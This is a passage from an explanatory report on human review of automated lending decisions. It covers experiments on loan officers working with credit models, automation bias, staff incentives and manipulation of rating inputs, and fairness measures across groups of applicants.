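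Some missing facts will not trigger a referral. One adviser told Züger and colleagues about a couple in which the man had accepted a severance payment shortly before retirement. His pension would start in ten months, and the severance was enough to live on until then. The bank's rating system had no way to record this and treated him as having no income. When no income is recorded, a system will usually recommend refusal with confidence, so neither a score band nor a measure of uncertainty would catch the mistake.

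An adviser who hears an applicant's explanation can notice a problem that the automated process misses. Staff at the German banks can bypass that process in such cases, and another interviewee described manually approving a home loan for parents on parental leave. Someone who applies online alone may have nobody to notice the problem and no free-text box to explain it in. For these applicants, a right to ask for a review may matter more than a well-chosen score band.

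### An experiment on disagreeing with the algorithm

*The Power of Disagreement*, by Wang, Zhang and Lu, reports a field experiment on whether people can improve the decisions of an algorithm that is usually right. Human evaluators first made their own decision on each loan application, then saw the algorithm's recommendation and made a final decision. The researchers varied whether the evaluators had limited or rich information about the applicant, and whether they saw the algorithm's rationale.

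The final decisions were better than those of either the evaluators or the algorithm alone. According to Lu's research page, *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, the comparison counted both correct approvals and correct denials. This makes it more informative than comparing default rates alone.

In an interview for ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu said the collaboration reduced wrongful refusals without significantly increasing risky approvals. The algorithm was highly accurate, so the gain came from a small number of cases where evaluators corrected it, and decisions got worse when they disagreed with it often.

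According to ASU News, the loan officers were "encouraged to critically evaluate" the recommendations. When the interviewer asked how, Lu described showing them the factors behind each recommendation and did not mention any instruction to be sceptical. An evaluator who can see these factors may notice that they contradict one another. For example, the algorithm might recommend refusing a shopkeeper while listing a steady income and a clean repayment record among its main reasons. When evaluators saw such contradictions, they were more likely to disagree with the algorithm, and more likely to be right when they did. Other differences between how people and the algorithm made decisions also led to disagreement, but not to better results.

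Showing the rationale improved the joint decisions when evaluators had rich information but made them worse when information was limited, presumably because the evaluators had too few facts to test the explanation against. In a separate experiment, Lu and Zhang's *1 + 1 > 2?* (2025) found a similar pattern. People reduced the default rate when they had both extensive information and explanations, but added nothing to the machine's decisions when they had only one of the two. Lu and Zhang worked with a Chinese microlending platform and judged the results by default rates, according to W. P. Carey School of Business' *Better together* (2025), so a stricter approval policy could explain some of that gain.

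Lu presents the fall in wrongful refusals as an improvement in fairness, because a wrongful refusal harms a qualified applicant. However, a fall in the total number of wrongful refusals does not show that the collaboration treated different groups more equally.

The finding on risky approvals also leaves some doubt about profit. With the costs used above, 4 extra false approvals per 1,000 applications, an increase of 0.4 percentage points, would cancel the gain from preventing 20 false denials. Many experiments could miss an increase that small. Lu did not give the size of either change in the interview.

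The experiment tested careful review more than selective referral. Evaluators had to form a view before they saw the recommendation, which means reading every file properly. Many lenders would find that too expensive. But if most of the benefit comes from a few contradictory recommendations, a lender could try to detect the contradictions automatically and refer only those applications to a person.

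### Withholding an uncertain prediction or flagging it

When a lender refers an application, it must choose what to show the reviewer. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares withholding an uncertain prediction, so that the reviewer decides without it, with showing the prediction and a yellow flag that warns of the uncertainty.

Withholding an uncertain prediction prevents the reviewer from copying it, but also discards information, since the prediction may still be better than the reviewer's guess. Flagging the prediction as uncertain keeps that information but relies on the reviewer to interpret the warning sensibly. Sargeant and colleagues worry most about a reviewer who sees a flagged recommendation to approve and refuses the applicant, perhaps out of prejudice or a general dislike of uncertainty.

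They measure uncertainty by entropy. For a default probability p, the entropy in bits is

H = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p).

Entropy is zero when the model is certain and reaches its maximum of 1 when the predicted probability of default is 50%. This suits the model in their analysis, which predicts the more likely outcome and so switches from approval to refusal at 50%. Most lenders have a much lower cutoff. At a break-even probability of 16.7%, entropy is only 0.65. A lender that flagged every prediction with an entropy of at least 0.9 would flag applicants with a default probability between about 32% and 68%. It should refuse all of these on the model's estimate, while the borderline applicants, whose default probability is near 16.7%, would not be flagged.

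Entropy also does not distinguish a well-supported estimate from a poorly supported one. The two applicants with a 10% risk in the earlier example have the same entropy, although the model had data on thousands of borrowers similar to the first and only a dozen similar to the second. A lender that wants reviewers to look at thin files needs a separate measure of how far off the estimate could be.

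### The equality-law argument

Sargeant and colleagues argue that flagging is legally safer than withholding in the UK. Under the Equality Act 2010, a rule that applies to everyone can be indirect discrimination if it puts people who share a protected characteristic, such as race or sex, at a particular disadvantage. Such a rule is lawful only if the lender can show it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

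Suppose a lender has few past borrowers from an ethnic minority, so its model is less certain in its predictions about members of that group. If the lender withholds uncertain predictions, members of the group will more often have to wait for a manual decision, which may depend on the officer they get. Sargeant and colleagues argue that this alone counts as a disadvantage, even before anyone compares approval rates.

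The lender could reply that it wants to prevent errors, which is a legitimate aim. It would then have to show that withholding predictions reduces errors and that it could not achieve this with a less discriminatory method, such as recalibrating the model, setting different uncertainty thresholds for different groups, or using flags. Flagging has a better chance of passing this test because everyone goes through the same process and the reviewer still sees the prediction. It could still be unlawful if flags led reviewers to refuse more people from a protected group.

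Sargeant and colleagues think neither method is likely to be direct discrimination, because uncertainty has many causes and is only loosely related to any one characteristic. These are legal arguments, not court rulings, and the researchers accept that nobody yet knows whether flags improve decisions in practice.

Sargeant and colleagues cite Angelova, Dobbie and Yang to show that most overrides by lenders are no better than random or favour people who are already advantaged. But that study examined judges deciding whether to release defendants before trial. Judges and loan officers have different information, incentives and feedback, so the result is a reason to test lenders' overrides but does not show how good they are. The lending studies discussed earlier are somewhat more favourable to approving overrides, although they measured repayment and profit, not the effects on under-represented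 groups.

### Whether reviewers check the model's work

Automation bias is the tendency of reviewers to accept a system's output without checking it. *Another potential AI problem* (Crosman, 2026) reported in June that bank leaders were starting to worry about workers who miss the mistakes of models that are usually right.

Keeping reviewers attentive gets harder as models improve. Suppose a model is right about 98 of every 100 files that a reviewer sees, and a proper check takes 20 minutes. The reviewer will work for nearly 17 hours, on average, to find one mistake. A reviewer who agrees every time will be right 98% of the time and finish much sooner. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua's study of recruiters, sets out a formal model of this incentive, in which a better algorithm can lead to worse joint decisions because people stop paying attention.

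Selective referral should help, since reviewers see more files in which the model could be wrong. But flags can lose their effect if reviewers see too many. In *Algorithmic Advice, Human Review, and Shared Liability*, Yang (2025) analyses what happens when starting a review is costly. The reviewer may use the algorithm's advice to decide whether to open a file at all. The best system may then send the reviewer the same message about some applicants just above the cutoff and some just below it, because telling the reviewer which files deserve attention matters more than ranking them precisely.

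In the best available experiment with loan staff, the main problem was too little reliance on the AI, the opposite of automation bias. Dreyfuss and Hoong recruited 149 American loan specialists, with an average of 12 years' experience, to judge simplified versions of real loan applications. The specialists earned a 10-cent bonus for each correct decision. They judged ten applications under each of five conditions, some of which included output from an AI model.

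| Basis for the decision | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Approve everyone | 66% |
| Specialist with the application only | 68% |
| Specialist who also saw the AI's repayment probability | 70% |
| Specialist told whether that probability was above 50% | 74% |
| AI alone | 82% |

The specialists had no information that the AI lacked, but they gave their own impressions too much weight and overrode the AI too often. Telling them only whether the AI's figure was above or below 50% worked better than giving them the exact figure, because it led them to follow recommendations they might otherwise have dismissed as marginal. Most of the improvement came from fewer false denials. Using 30% or 70% as the threshold worked no better than giving the specialists no AI at all.

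Whether the specialists saw the application or the AI's output first made no systematic difference. This is mild evidence that reviewers won't anchor on a score if they see it first, though the specialists saw the AI's output first in only a tenth of cases.

A lender could not use the 50% message unchanged, because participants in the experiment earned the same for avoiding either error, which makes the break-even default probability 50%. If a repaid loan earned $1,000 and a default lost $5,000, lending to someone with a 45% chance of default would lose $1,700 on average. The message would then have to state whether the chance of repayment was above 83.3%, which the experiment did not test. The specialists also spent less than a minute on a typical case and could not interview anyone. The results show how experienced staff handle a model's output when they have nothing to add, which is a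 reason not to refer such cases to them.

### What bank staff say about their own role

Züger and colleagues held a roundtable with 13 experts and interviewed 19, ten of whom worked for lenders. The experts generally said that people make the final decision, and that a risk analyst may approve an applicant with a poor rating or refuse one with a good rating. This suggests German analysts have real authority. The study did not measure how often they used this authority or how the loans performed, and staff may overstate their influence.

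Several of the researchers' observations suggest that giving staff the authority to override recommendations is not enough. Some employees who used the recommendation system every day called it AI, although managers said that it followed fixed rules. Staff who overestimate a system may be slow to challenge it. They may also avoid overrides if their employer punishes individual mistakes, because following the recommendation gives them an excuse when a loan goes bad.

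The interviews also include examples of human review that could increase false denials. One adviser described colleagues who turned down a sound business because the bank had once suffered a default in the same industry. A financial researcher recalled a bank representative saying that the bank would refuse even a consumer loan that looked good if the employee had a bad feeling about it. In both examples, staff used their own judgment rather than deferring to the machine, but one default by another business or a bad feeling is weak evidence against an applicant.

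Poor information can also make reviewers less attentive. Lu's page describes an experiment in which 59 professional evaluators assessed 1,000 microloan applications, some of them written with a language model. When 60–75% of applicants used one, the evaluators found it harder to tell applicants apart, put in less effort and became more reluctant to approve. A lender that refers applications to reviewers because the files contain little information may get the same reaction unless the reviewers can collect better information.

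Lu and colleagues also tested a prompt that tells microloan evaluators they are the main decision-makers. Evaluators who received it processed information more deeply and felt more responsible. According to the summary, decisions were no worse, which is a weaker result than improved accuracy. More engaged reviewers can improve decisions only if there is useful information for them to find.

### The experiments under way

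Dreyfuss and Hoong used their first experiment to predict that tailoring the AI's message to each specialist would raise accuracy by another 2.5 percentage points. Someone who tends to ignore the AI may respond better to a different threshold. *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction* (Hoong and Dreyfuss, 2025) describes a second experiment, registered to test this prediction with 200–300 loan staff. The entry, last updated in May 2025, lists the trial as ongoing and gives no results. They are also running experiments in which people have private information, such as an interview that the AI cannot use. Those will be a fairer test of referral because the reviewers will have information the AI lacks.

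A trial inside a bank could reveal more about actual lending. Su (2025) registered a plan for one, *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking*, to run from September 2025 to September 2026. A random group of loan officers would get an AI assistant trained on the bank's past loans. The main outcomes are the approval rate and the performance of approved loans. If loan terms are similar in both groups, the researchers can use these outcomes to tell which group made fewer false denials. The published results of the car-loan experiment do not allow that comparison.

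## What sales targets and local discretion do to lending decisions

The American loan specialists who earned 10 cents for each correct decision had equal reason to avoid false denials and false approvals. Lenders rarely pay their own staff that way. A car dealer earns nothing on a refused loan, and a branch seller needs approvals to meet a monthly target, whereas an underwriter whose manager keeps a list of bad loans has more reason to refuse. When what pays the employee or dealer differs from what is good for the lender, the two have an agency conflict. This conflict can distort lending even where a model makes the final decision, because staff may still choose which applications to send, change the score's inputs, set the price, or approve exceptions to policy.

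A seller who talks someone out of applying may cause a false denial that leaves no record. Sellers who want approvals can send the same application to many lenders. If each of five lenders has a 10% chance of wrongly approving a risky buyer, and their errors are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one approves. Applying to many lenders also protects good borrowers. If each lender has a 20% chance of wrongly refusing a good borrower, again independently, the chance that all five refuse is 0.03%. Lenders buy the same credit reports and tend to make the same mistakes, so both effects are weaker in practice.

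Staff who enter the information behind a credit score can leave out a debt or give a generous answer to a question about a firm's management. Those who control exceptions can lend more than policy allows, or arrange the loan so that it needs no exception, as the car lender's underwriters did just below the 125% limit. Paying staff by loan volume gives them a reason to do these things to get more loans approved. Other sales pressure can have the same effect. Officers at the Chinese lender did worse when they were behind on their targets, and suppliers took more risk with customers they were competing for.

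### The employee's own break-even point

Suppose an employee receives a bonus B when a borrower repays and loses an amount D when one defaults. The employee gains by approving anyone whose probability of default is below B / (B + D). The lender's break-even probability follows the same formula, and in the earlier examples it is 16.7%.

| Employee's pay if the borrower repays | If the borrower defaults | Whom the employee gains by approving |
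|---|---|---|
| +$10 | +$10 | Everyone |
| +$10 | −$20 | Applicants with a risk below 33.3% |
| +$10 | −$50 | Applicants with a risk below 16.7% |
| +$2 | −$50 | Applicants with a risk below 3.8% |

The top row shows pay based purely on loan volume. The bottom row describes an employee who gets little reward for a good loan and a lot of blame for a bad one. This employee would refuse an applicant with a 10% chance of default, even though the lender would gain by approving the loan. Fear of blame may help explain why branch staff at the South African lender refused so many people who later repaid loans approved on a second look.

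The deduction has to be five times the bonus to match the lender's cutoff, and a deduction that large is hard to collect from someone on an ordinary salary. Employees also care about their reputation and about doing the job well, so pay only partly determines their decisions.

### A bank that began to pay for volume

*Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) studied a large US bank whose small-business loan officers had always earned a fixed salary. In January 2005, the bank cut the salaries of about half the officers in its New England division by 20% and offered them a bonus. The bonus formula gave half its weight to the dollar amount they lent and a quarter each to the number of loans and the speed of their decisions. Defaults were not part of the formula, but officers lost the bonus if reviewers judged more than 5% of their approvals unsatisfactory.

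The bank did not assign officers to the new pay at random, although the researchers call this a controlled experiment. After several mergers the bank still had two personnel systems, and it introduced the new pay in only one. The two groups had received similar applications and made similar decisions in 2004, which makes the comparison fairly convincing. The study covers more than 30,000 applications.

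| | Fixed salary | Volume pay |
|---|---|---|
| Applications approved | 44–51% | 59% |
| Loans larger than the applicant had requested | 3.5% | 17.4% |
| Loans at least 90 days overdue within a year | 4.2% | 5.2% |

Paying loan officers by volume increased the number of loans by 31%, their average size by 15% and the default rate by 24%. The bank had wanted officers to find new customers, but the number of applications barely changed. Officers instead approved a larger share of applicants, and fewer of those approved withdrew.

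For every 100 loans made under the old pay, 4.2 defaulted within a year. Under the new pay, there were 131 loans for every 100 before, and 6.8 of the 131 defaulted within a year. If the original 100 borrowers behaved as before, roughly 2.6 of the 31 additional loans defaulted, or about 8%. More than 28 of the 31 did not default in that first year, and many of them would presumably have been false denials under the old pay. Volume pay therefore had much the same effect as a looser cutoff. These were five-year loans, so more defaults probably followed. In the first version of the paper, Agarwal and Ben-David estimated that about 10% of the loans under the new pay were likely to lose money.

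### Why soft information lost weight

Loan officers at this bank interviewed each applicant, recorded their opinion as a risk rating, and made the decision with the branch manager. Agarwal and Ben-David found that applicants approved by officers paid by volume had similar credit scores, risk ratings and interest rates to those approved by salaried officers, but more of them defaulted. The researchers infer that officers paid by volume were approving applications that looked good on paper and ignoring unfavourable information from the interviews.

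An officer who earns more by deciding quickly and approving has little reason to follow up doubts about an applicant. The approval decisions give this some support, since the weight of the officer's own rating fell by 67% while the weight of outside credit scores nearly doubled.

However, the evidence that defaults rose is stronger than the evidence for why they rose. The estimates for the officer's rating are imprecise, and larger loans may explain some of the defaults. Under fixed salaries, loans above the amount requested were 2.8 percentage points more likely to default than other loans. Under volume pay, the gap was 4.6 points. Agarwal and Ben-David also interpreted the evidence differently in the first version of the paper, where they reported that officers had *more* influence on approvals under volume pay, but that their recommendations conveyed no more information.

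Paying officers by volume also made defaults harder to predict from earlier loans. Agarwal and Ben-David built a model from the 2004 loans that predicted defaults in 2005 among salaried officers' loans, but not among those of officers on volume pay. It failed mainly on loans larger than the applicant had requested, which had been rare in 2004. The bank's risk managers noticed the extra defaults, and in early 2006 the bank put everyone back on a fixed salary.

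### Retyping an application until it passes

A lender could try to solve this problem by taking away the officers' judgement. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) studied a major European bank that had done so. Its software used only hard information to rate consumer-loan applicants from 1 (best) to 24, and automatically refused anyone rated worse than the cutoff. Officers could not override a refusal, but they entered the data and could change it and ask for a new rating.

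Officers could earn a bonus of up to 25% of their salary, based on the volume and terms of their loans but not on defaults. The bank also ranked them against each other at least once a week. The researchers had records of 242,011 applications from May 2008 to June 2010, including every rating attempt. In May 2009, one officer made five attempts in 13 minutes to rate an applicant who needed an 11 or better.

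| Time | Monthly income | Existing debts | Rating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4:03 pm | €1,900 | €23,000 | 12 | Refused |
| 4:14 pm | €1,950 | €23,000 | 12 | Refused |
| 4:15 pm | €1,950 | €10,000 | 11 | Passed, but the officer did not proceed |
| 4:15 pm | €1,950 | €19,000 | 12 | Refused |
| 4:16 pm | €1,950 | €10,000 | 11 | Approved |

The last change is hard to explain as a correction. But officers do correct honest mistakes, so repeated attempts alone do not prove manipulation. Berg and colleagues studied what happened when the bank tightened its cutoff from 14 to 11 in January 2009 without lowering officers' sales targets. Before the change, a rating of 12 passed, and officers made an average of 1.93 attempts on applications first rated 12. After the change, a 12 no longer passed, and the average rose to 2.76. For applications first rated 15, which were now further from passing,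 the average fell from 3.23 to 2.73.

Repeated attempts also predicted default among borrowers who only just passed. Before the change, 12.15% of those with more than two attempts defaulted within a year, compared with 7.09% of those with one or two. After the change, the figures were 10.11% and 7.83%. There was no clear difference in other rating classes. The first rating helped to predict default but the change in rating did not, which suggests that officers were not mostly correcting errors. Officers need a document to support a higher income, but they can leave out a debt without one. Defaults were also more common when officers lowered the debts or living costs recorded for an applicant, and when they made their attempts in quick succession.

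Only about one in six of the applications that failed at first eventually passed. Even at the new cutoff, about 90% of borrowers with more than two attempts did not default in the first year. A month before it tightened its policy, the bank would have accepted anyone with a rating of 12. Manipulation therefore probably prevented some false denials as well as causing false approvals. But the bank had not agreed to take these risks, and it charged these borrowers interest rates meant for safer ones.

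False data can also harm honest applicants if the bank later trains a model on that data. Suppose 1,000 borrowers have recorded debts below €10,000. For 900 of them the figure is true, and 4% default. For the other 100 an officer has left out some debts, and 12% default. A model trained on these records will estimate a default rate of 4.8% for people with low recorded debts. That is a fifth too high for those whose figures are true, so the bank may refuse some honest applicants.

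### What an automated decision still owes to people

Nobody at this bank could overrule the software's refusals, but the loan officer chose which debts to enter, how many times to submit an application and whether to grant a loan that passed. Managers set the cutoff, the targets and the bonus. To find out how automated its decisions are, a lender has to check where the data come from as well as who has the final say.

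The bank could have found the problem in its own records, because one risk-management system stored every attempt, while the official files kept only the last. Officers were generally unaware of this, and the risk managers rarely used the system. Between the first and last attempts, the part of the rating based on income, costs, assets and debts improved. The parts based on an outside credit score and the customer's account history, which officers could not easily change, hardly moved. A lender can therefore give staff less to manipulate by taking more of its data directly from credit bureaus and bank accounts, although it may also lose the chance to correct a mistake.

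### Freedom to set the price

In the US car market, a lender that approves an application quotes the dealer an interest rate. The dealer then agrees a rate with the customer, within limits. If that rate is higher than the lender's, the dealer keeps the difference. Phillips, Şimşek and van Ryzin, in *The Effectiveness of Field Price Discretion*, analysed 2.1 million applications that one such lender approved over several years from 2009. Customers took up 69% of the loans.

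Dealers had little freedom over loans with a manufacturer's subsidy. On other loans, they changed the rate 60% of the time and raised it more often than they lowered it.

| Lender's risk tier | Share of loans with a changed rate | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (safest) | 66.9% | +0.69 |
| 2 | 56.8% | −0.03 |
| 3 | 46.9% | 0.00 |
| 4 | 42.9% | −0.57 |
| 5 (riskiest) | 43.8% | −0.91 |

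To find out whether dealers were using local knowledge, Phillips and colleagues predicted each loan's rate from recorded facts and from the rates on similar loans in other regions. The gap between the actual and predicted rates helped explain which customers took the loan, as it would if dealers charged more to people willing to pay more. The researchers found no such pattern at an online lender that set all its prices centrally.

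They estimate that the dealers' discretion raised profit by about 11% compared with fixed prices. If headquarters had optimised prices using national data, profit could have risen by up to a further 20%. Both figures rely on a model of how customers would have responded to rates they were not offered. The optimisation also counts the dealer's share of what the customer pays, so the lender alone would presumably gain less. Phillips also worked for Nomis Solutions, a pricing-software company with an interest in the case for central pricing.

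The dealers seem to have known mainly what customers would pay, and much less about whether they would repay. *Auto Dealer Loan Intermediation* (Low, Lanning and colleagues, 2020) reports that many car buyers react less to finance charges than to the price of the vehicle, so a dealer can easily earn more by raising the interest rate. Borrowers have brought class actions claiming that such pricing is discriminatory. All the applicants had already passed the lender's checks, so the profit from discretion is not evidence that sales staff would be good at deciding whom to approve.

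A second lender shows how much the effect of discretion depends on how staff are paid. Phillips (2013), in *The Effects of Field Price Discretion on Credit Pricing and Risk*, compared the car lender with a Canadian lender of unsecured personal loans. Discretion reduced the Canadian lender's profit by 1.4% and left its loss rate unchanged. Its staff gave the biggest discounts to loyal customers, who were the least likely to turn down a higher rate. Car dealers kept the profit from higher rates, but the Canadian staff earned bonuses mainly for volume and customer satisfaction. Once Phillips accounted for each customer's region and loyalty, the staff's pricing showed no further sign of local knowledge. The lender already recorded both and could have used them to set prices itself.

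### Ratings from distant branches

The European bank where distant branches obtained less credit for firms with the same score let its officers add soft information in two ways. They answered a questionnaire about matters such as a firm's management and strategy, and software converted their answers into points. Nobody at headquarters checked the answers, and officers could try different ones before saving them. Officers could also propose an override with written reasons, but a headquarters unit had to approve any improvement in the rating. Filomeni and colleagues examined how officers used these powers on 550 applications from medium-sized and large companies in 2011 and 2012.

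| Estimated chance that the officer... | Branch near headquarters | Distant branch |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the rating through the questionnaire | 21.5% | 47.6% |
| Improves the rating through the questionnaire | 1.5% | 17% |
| Overrides the rating with written reasons | 24.2% | 4.9% |

(The columns compare branches at the 10th and 90th percentiles of distance.)

The researchers suspect that officers in distant branches inflated ratings where nobody would check, hoping for bonuses and promotion. The officers may instead have had good news about their clients and not expected strangers at headquarters to believe it. The ratings data are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

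The managers who approved the loans apparently had doubts, since each doubling of their distance from the officer was associated with roughly 14–20% less credit. In a later version of the paper, Filomeni and colleagues report that the reduction was larger when the rating included favourable soft information. In *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms*, Brown, Schaller and colleagues (2015) found a similar pattern in small-business lending at Swiss banks. Officers proposed inflated ratings when a colleague had to approve them, and the colleagues expected this and partly reversed it.

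Such corrections protect the bank on average but penalise the clients of honest officers. If a manager takes one notch off every rating from a distant branch, a firm with an accurate rating ends up one notch too low and may not get the loan it needs. In *Hardening Soft Information*, Filomeni, Udell and Zazzaro (2021) report that, on average, distance had no direct effect on whether borrowers later got into trouble. The caution may therefore have been unnecessary, unless the smaller loans kept the borrowers out of trouble.

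### Paying staff to avoid bad loans

In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper tested whether a penalty for defaults makes loan officers more careful. They recruited 206 officers from Indian banks to judge real applications that a lender had already processed, for unsecured small-business loans of about $3,000 to $10,000. Each session had six files: four from borrowers who had repaid on time, one from a borrower who had fallen behind and one that the lender had refused. The researchers randomly varied how they paid the officers.

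- Under the basic scheme, officers earned 20 rupees for approving a loan that performed, nothing for approving one that defaulted and 10 rupees for refusing. On pay alone, they should have approved anyone with less than a 50% chance of default. Refusing a bad loan instead of approving it gained them 10 rupees, less than five minutes' ordinary wages for a typical participant.
- Under volume pay, they earned a bonus for every loan they approved.
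- Under the penalty scheme, they earned more for a loan that performed and lost money on one that defaulted.

Officers examined files more thoroughly and spotted more bad loans under the penalty than under the basic scheme. Profit per approved loan rose by up to 3.5% of the median loan, or about $220, and lending fell only slightly. Volume pay reduced profit per loan by up to 5%, or about $320. Officers on volume pay still refused some applications, even though every refusal cost them money, which suggests they cared about more than the bonus.

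They also gave applicants better risk ratings, by up to 0.3 standard deviations, even though the ratings did not affect their pay. A lender that relies on its officers' ratings may therefore think its loans are as safe as ever while their quality is falling. This could be why the ratings at the American bank did not worsen when officers were paid by volume.

The penalty scheme would be harder to run in a bank. When Cole and colleagues delayed officers' payment by three months, effort fell by 5–14%, and many defaults happen much later than that. The officers also had no contact with applicants, so the experiment cannot show how a penalty affects the use of soft information. An officer who will lose money on a default may stop approving unusual applicants who have a good explanation.

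Lending fell only slightly, but some of the people refused may have been good borrowers. The researchers could check whether borrowers had been wrongly refused in five of the six files, because they knew whether those borrowers had repaid.

A lender can also give the decision to someone who does not sell loans. In *Playing the Devil's Advocate*, Berg (2015) studied 75,000 applications to a bank that required a risk manager's approval for mortgages above a risk threshold. Berg compared loans on either side of the threshold and found that requiring approval reduced default rates by more than half. However, a risk manager who is not rewarded for good loans (the bottom row of the pay table) could achieve the same reduction by refusing many people who would have repaid.

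In 2002 and 2003, some Chinese banks gave individual loan officers more authority. *The Impact of Incentives and Communication Costs on Information Production and Use* (Qian, Strahan and Yang, 2015) found that the banks' internal ratings then became better at predicting how loans turned out. Officers seem to have gathered better information once the decision was theirs, the opposite of what happened at the American bank, where the bonus rewarded officers for lending more and deciding faster.

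## Whether people or models treat groups of applicants more equally

Loan officers may use their discretion more readily for some applicants than for others. At the Chinese lender, for example, officers made worse decisions about borrowers from their own province. A model may have less information about one group of applicants than another, and so make more mistakes about that group. Whether people or models are fairer depends partly on what counts as equal treatment.

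### Three tests that give different answers

Suppose groups A and B each contain 1,000 applicants. In group A, 800 have a 10% chance of default and 200 have a 30% chance. In group B, 500 have a 10% chance and 500 have a 30% chance. A lender that knows these chances and breaks even at a 16.7% chance of default will approve everyone with a 10% chance and refuse everyone with a 30% chance in both groups.

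This lender treats applicants of equal risk equally, but it refuses 20% of group A and 50% of group B. Its false-denial rate, the share of applicants who would have repaid but are refused, also differs between the groups. It refuses 140 of the 860 people in group A who would have repaid (16.3%) and 350 of the 800 in group B (43.8%). Equal false-denial rates are often called "equal opportunity", a measure that *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) traces to a 2016 paper by Hardt and others.

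The lender could equalise either rate by approving some of the riskier people in group B.

| Policy | Refused in A | Refused in B | False-denial rate in A | False-denial rate in B | Cost to the lender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same cutoff for everyone | 20% | 50% | 16.3% | 43.8% | – |
| Equal refusal rates | 20% | 20% | 16.3% | 17.5% | $240,000 |
| Equal false-denial rates | 20% | 18.6% | 16.3% | 16.3% | $251,000 |

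Under the second and third policies, the lender approves at least 300 people in group B who are as risky as those it refuses in group A. It could also equalise the rates by refusing more people in group A, but that would not help anyone in group B.

In *Measuring Fairness in the U.S. Mortgage Market* (2025), Elzayn, Freyaldenhoven and colleagues applied six definitions of fairness to American mortgages and found that the definitions led to very different conclusions. Earlier theoretical work had shown that a lender generally can't satisfy several such definitions at once.

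Default rates among approved borrowers can also mislead, because they can differ between groups even when a lender applies the same cutoff to everyone. In the data used by Elzayn and colleagues, 8.3% of Black borrowers and 2.3% of White borrowers fell at least 90 days behind within two years. This gap doesn't prove that lenders were more lenient with Black applicants. Suppose every approved borrower has a default risk of either 1% or 14%. If 10% of White borrowers and 56% of Black borrowers have the higher risk, a single cutoff produces average default rates of 2.3% and 8.3%.

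Refusal rates are easy to measure, but false-denial rates are harder because lenders don't observe whether refused applicants would have repaid (the selective labels problem). *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that the equal-opportunity gap is always zero when a lender measures it only among approved applicants. Nobody in that sample was refused, so the false-denial rate is zero for every group. Reject inference can estimate the missing outcomes, but it may be least accurate for the groups that the lender has rarely approved. Most of the studies below therefore compare refusals or loan terms rather than false denials.

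### Pandemic loans that carried no risk for the lender

The clearest evidence that automation can reduce unequal treatment comes from the Paycheck Protection Program, the US government's pandemic loan program for small businesses. Private lenders made the loans, but the government guaranteed them in full and set their terms. Lenders received far more applications than they could process, so they had to choose which firms to serve.

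*Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (Howell, Kuchler and colleagues, 2024) studied 20 small and medium-sized banks that automated their processing during the programme. Outside software companies did most of the work, while the bank's website stayed the same for applicants. The average share of loans going to Black-owned firms rose from 4.4% before automation to 12.0% afterwards. The increase was 6 percentage points larger than at similar banks that did not automate. The two sets of banks had followed similar trends beforehand, which makes it more likely that automation caused the change.

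Some of the increase had nothing to do with prejudice, because automation cut the cost of processing and so made small loans more attractive to lenders. Lenders earned a fee of 5% on small loans. The median loan was $14,886 for a Black-owned firm and $23,700 for a White-owned one, so the fees were about $744 and $1,185. A bank that spent $900 of staff time on each application would have lost money on the first loan and made money on the second. But automation still raised the share by 4.3 percentage points when the researchers allowed for loan size, location and other firm characteristics.

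Howell and colleagues also studied about 280,000 applications from Lendio, an online marketplace that sent applicants to lenders more or less at random. Black-owned firms were 3.9 percentage points less likely than similar firms to get a loan when Lendio sent them to a conventional lender, but there was no racial gap at the highly automated online lenders. Automation at the 20 banks also had a larger effect in areas with more hostility towards Black people, as measured by racist Google searches and other indicators. Both findings suggest that some bank staff had been treating equally eligible firms unequally.

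The study does not show whether a model that predicts default treats groups fairly, because lenders bore no credit risk. The software collected applications, verified payrolls, and checked for fraud and eligibility, but didn't have to predict who would repay. In ordinary lending, a bank that removed a prejudiced officer would still need to estimate risk, and its estimates could be worse for Black-owned firms. One of the researchers also worked for Ocrolus, which analyses financial documents for lenders and supplied some of the data.

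### A gender gap below a cutoff in Peru

A Peruvian bank bore the risk of default when it automated some of its loan approvals in 2012 and 2013. Small-business owners applying for a loan used a tablet to answer questions designed to measure personality, intelligence and integrity. Software turned the answers into a score. Applicants above a cutoff automatically received an offer, with the amount tied to the score. A loan officer decided on those below it after visiting the business and looking at the applicant's credit-bureau score.

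Arraiz, Bruhn and Ruiz-Ortega (2026), in *Does Automatic Loan Approval Reduce Gender Bias in SME Lending?*, compared men and women close to the cutoff and found no gender gap in refusals on either side of it. Officers offered loans to about 80% of both men and women below the cutoff, and everyone above it received an offer.

The gender gap appeared after the offer. Below the cutoff, 48% of men took out a new loan within six months, and the share of women was 18 percentage points lower after adjusting for background. Women who borrowed received loans about 61% smaller than men's. Above the cutoff, neither measure differed significantly between men and women. The researchers think officers offered women smaller loans, which led more women to decline. This is plausible, but the data cover only the loans people took, not the amounts offered. The loans could also come from any lender, since many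 applicants used this bank's offer to borrow elsewhere.

The evidence that automation closed the gap is weaker than the evidence that a gap existed. The take-up analysis covered only 279 applicants. The estimated gap was 18 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 35 points. The gap shrank by an estimated 21 points at the cutoff, but the confidence interval for that change includes zero. There was also no gender gap in new loans near the cutoff before the pilot. Arraiz and colleagues suggest that this bank's officers were inexperienced with small businesses and that experienced officers might have shown less bias.

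Women were no more likely than men to have overdue debts two years later, so the officers had no good reason to offer them less. Automatic approval didn't raise defaults either, even though it gave offers to the one in five applicants whom officers would probably have refused. Some of those refusals were presumably false denials, but they affected men and women equally. A lender that checked only its refusal rates would therefore have missed the smaller offers to women. Such offers matter because someone who needs $3,000 to buy stock and is offered $1,200 may be little better off than someone who is refused.

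### What remains when software makes the recommendation

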